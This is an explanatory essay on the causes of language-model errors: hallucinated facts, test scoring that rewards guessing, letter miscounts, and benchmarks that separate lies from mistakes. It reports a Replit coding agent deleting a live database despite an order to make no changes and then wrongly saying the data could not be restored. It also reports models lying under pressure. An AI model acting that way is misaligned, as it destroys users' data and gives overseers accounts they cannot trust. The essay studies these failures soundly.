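Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of false outputs after this stage is at least about twice the rate at which the same model would misjudge whether a statement is valid. They derive a simpler estimate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

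A model could still say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for that answer and one gave partial credit. Where it gets no credit, a model that is 10% sure of a date has an expected score of 0.1 points if it guesses and zero if it says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose stating a required level of confidence, *t*, in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the same guess scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8 points on average. Guessing then has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

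*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, repeats the argument that one-off facts lead to unavoidable errors at first and that scoring by accuracy then rewards guessing. Human ratings may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

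Some researchers think better training can never eliminate such errors. The *System Hallucination Scale* paper describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must give wrong outputs for some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer some questions from a fixed list or with a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never invent anything. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* also says models can abstain when uncertain. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether declining to answer counts as a failure.

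Models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 microbe species that don't exist. The prompt allowed the models to reply "NA" for an unknown species, but they invented an answer in 34% of cases overall. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model.

Ignorance and a habit of answering explain these fabrications better than false belief does. A guess may still reflect a slight leaning towards one answer, but that leaning is usually too weak to count as a belief by Ying and colleagues' threshold.

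### Miscounts

Kalai and colleagues also asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but in ten attempts DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, and other chatbots gave answers as high as seven. As with "strawberry", the model receives the word in chunks, here "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted reliably.

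A poor method explains DeepSeek-V3's wrong count better than a false belief that the word contained two Ds. If the model had held that belief, spelling out the word would have given it evidence to the contrary. But its answers varied, and a model that spells the word first never makes the mistake. A wrong count can, however, produce a false belief. If a coding agent miscounts the columns in a file and then writes a program for that number of columns, the miscount explains the agent's false belief about the file, which in turn explains the faulty program.

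### Telling a mistake from a lie

A false belief explains a false statement only if the speaker believes what they said. To tell a mistake from a lie, an observer therefore needs evidence of the speaker's belief other than the statement itself. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test on this principle in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first ask a model about a fact neutrally, then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. They measure accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the truth, and honesty by comparing the pressured answer with the neutral one.

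*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes an honesty test with more than 1,500 examples. Suppose a model tells a neutral questioner that a product has a fault, then says it has none when writing as the maker's spokesperson. The second statement counts as a lie. If the model denies the fault in both answers, it is wrong but not dishonest. In some examples, the model must continue a draft that contains falsehoods or supply invented statistics. Others check whether it will stand by a falsehood it has already produced.

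Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Many models that scored well on tests of truthfulness lied readily under pressure. Their false statements in those situations didn't come from a lack of correct information, so giving them the facts would not have changed what they said.

The test depends on the neutral answer being a good guide to what the model believes. Smolin and Wilder's results support this for capable models, whose stated probabilities predicted their decisions well, but much less for weak ones. Calling the contradiction a lie also assumes that the model was trying to deceive someone. It may have been playing the role of spokesperson, as it plays Darwin, or it may have yielded to pressure, as GPT-4o did over the flat Earth. The effect on a person who reads the statement and buys the faulty product is much the same in each case.

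### The Replit agent

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs programs on request. By his public account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. It deleted his live database anyway. The agent then told him the data could not be restored because the service's rollback function would not work in this case, but when Lemkin tried the function himself, it worked.

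The deletion and the statement about restoring the data need separate explanations. A false belief could explain the deletion, such as if the agent mistook the live database for a test copy or thought it was already empty. If the agent mistook it for a test copy, it should also have treated it as one in other ways, and its earlier commands would show whether it did. A false belief about the database still wouldn't explain why the agent made any changes at all, since Lemkin had forbidden them. The agent may have lost track of that instruction among many others, or remembered it but failed to apply it.

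The claim that the data was lost looks more like a false belief. The four tests give this much:

- Lemkin's account does not include a controlled rewording of the question, so nobody can tell whether the agent would have said the same if he had asked, "Which backups do we have?"
- The agent reportedly also said that it had destroyed all earlier versions of the database. This related answer fits a false belief, but it also fits a single guess that the agent went on to elaborate, as GPT-4o did with the flat Earth.
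- The agent does not seem to have tried the rollback. An agent that believed it was useless would not try it, but neither would one that had never considered the matter.
- The successful rollback was excellent evidence. To learn anything from the agent's reaction, one would have to see whether it relied on the function the next time something went wrong, and not just whether it agreed that it had been mistaken.

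So the tests don't settle the question. Deleting a live database often is permanent, and a model that learned this from its training text might wrongly apply it to Replit's service. It might equally have had no information about the rollback function and produced the text that usually follows a message about a deleted database. A lie is less likely without some sign that the agent represented the data as recoverable, such as a note saying so in its working or a correct answer to a neutral question.

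When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing empty results from the database. One reason to be careful with this explanation is that an embarrassed engineer might say the same thing. By then the conversation showed that the database had been deleted and the user was unhappy, so the agent was likely to write an apology with a human-sounding motive, whatever had caused the deletion. Training that favours confident answers would make it even less likely to write "I can't tell why I did that".

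The agent could reread its earlier messages and commands, but these do not record the calculations that produced them. Sutradhar and Roger note, citing earlier work, that even the reasoning a model writes out before an answer may not reflect what produced the answer. An explanation written afterwards is even less likely to reflect that. People have a milder form of the same problem, as three-year-olds showed with the tube of Smarties.

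The agent's report of empty results is still a useful lead, because an engineer can check the logs for them. A better way to find the cause would be to recreate the situation with a copy of the database and change one thing at a time. In some runs, the agent would read a page explaining that rollback works. In others, the database would be clearly labeled as live, or the instruction not to change anything would be repeated just before the risky step. If only the label prevented the deletion, the best explanation would be that the agent had a false belief about which database it was using.

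### Correcting the wrong cause

People who think a chatbot has a false belief usually tell it the right answer. When the chatbot thanks them and repeats the correction, they conclude that they have solved the problem. But a model that had been guessing, or one that agrees with whatever it is told, would respond the same way. The table shows what is likely to happen after the correction, depending on the real cause.

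| Cause of the error | After the user states the right answer | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong training data | The error returns in the next conversation | Store the correction where the model will read it each time, or retrain the model |
| A wrong document | The model may read the document again and repeat the error | Correct the document |
| A guess | The model invents the next reference instead | Let it search, check the source, and accept "I don't know" |
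| Agreement with the user | The model gives up the right answer as easily when someone else objects | Ask in a new conversation without hinting at the answer |
| A miscount | The model miscounts the next word | Have it spell out the word or run a program |
| A role | The character may concede the point and make a similar error later | Ask the model to answer outside the role |
| Pressure to say something false | Nothing changes, since the model already gives the right answer elsewhere | Remove the instruction or incentive |

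Explaining an error as a false belief probably does the most harm when a chatbot invents references. A user who points out that an article doesn't exist may get an apology and a second reference, and may trust the second more because the chatbot seems to have learned from the correction. If the chatbot invented the first reference because it lacked information, the second is no more reliable.

In Lemkin's case, telling the agent that rollback works would have corrected what it said about the backup but would not have made another deletion less likely. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones. This separation protects the live data whether an agent has a false belief, forgets an instruction or makes a slip.
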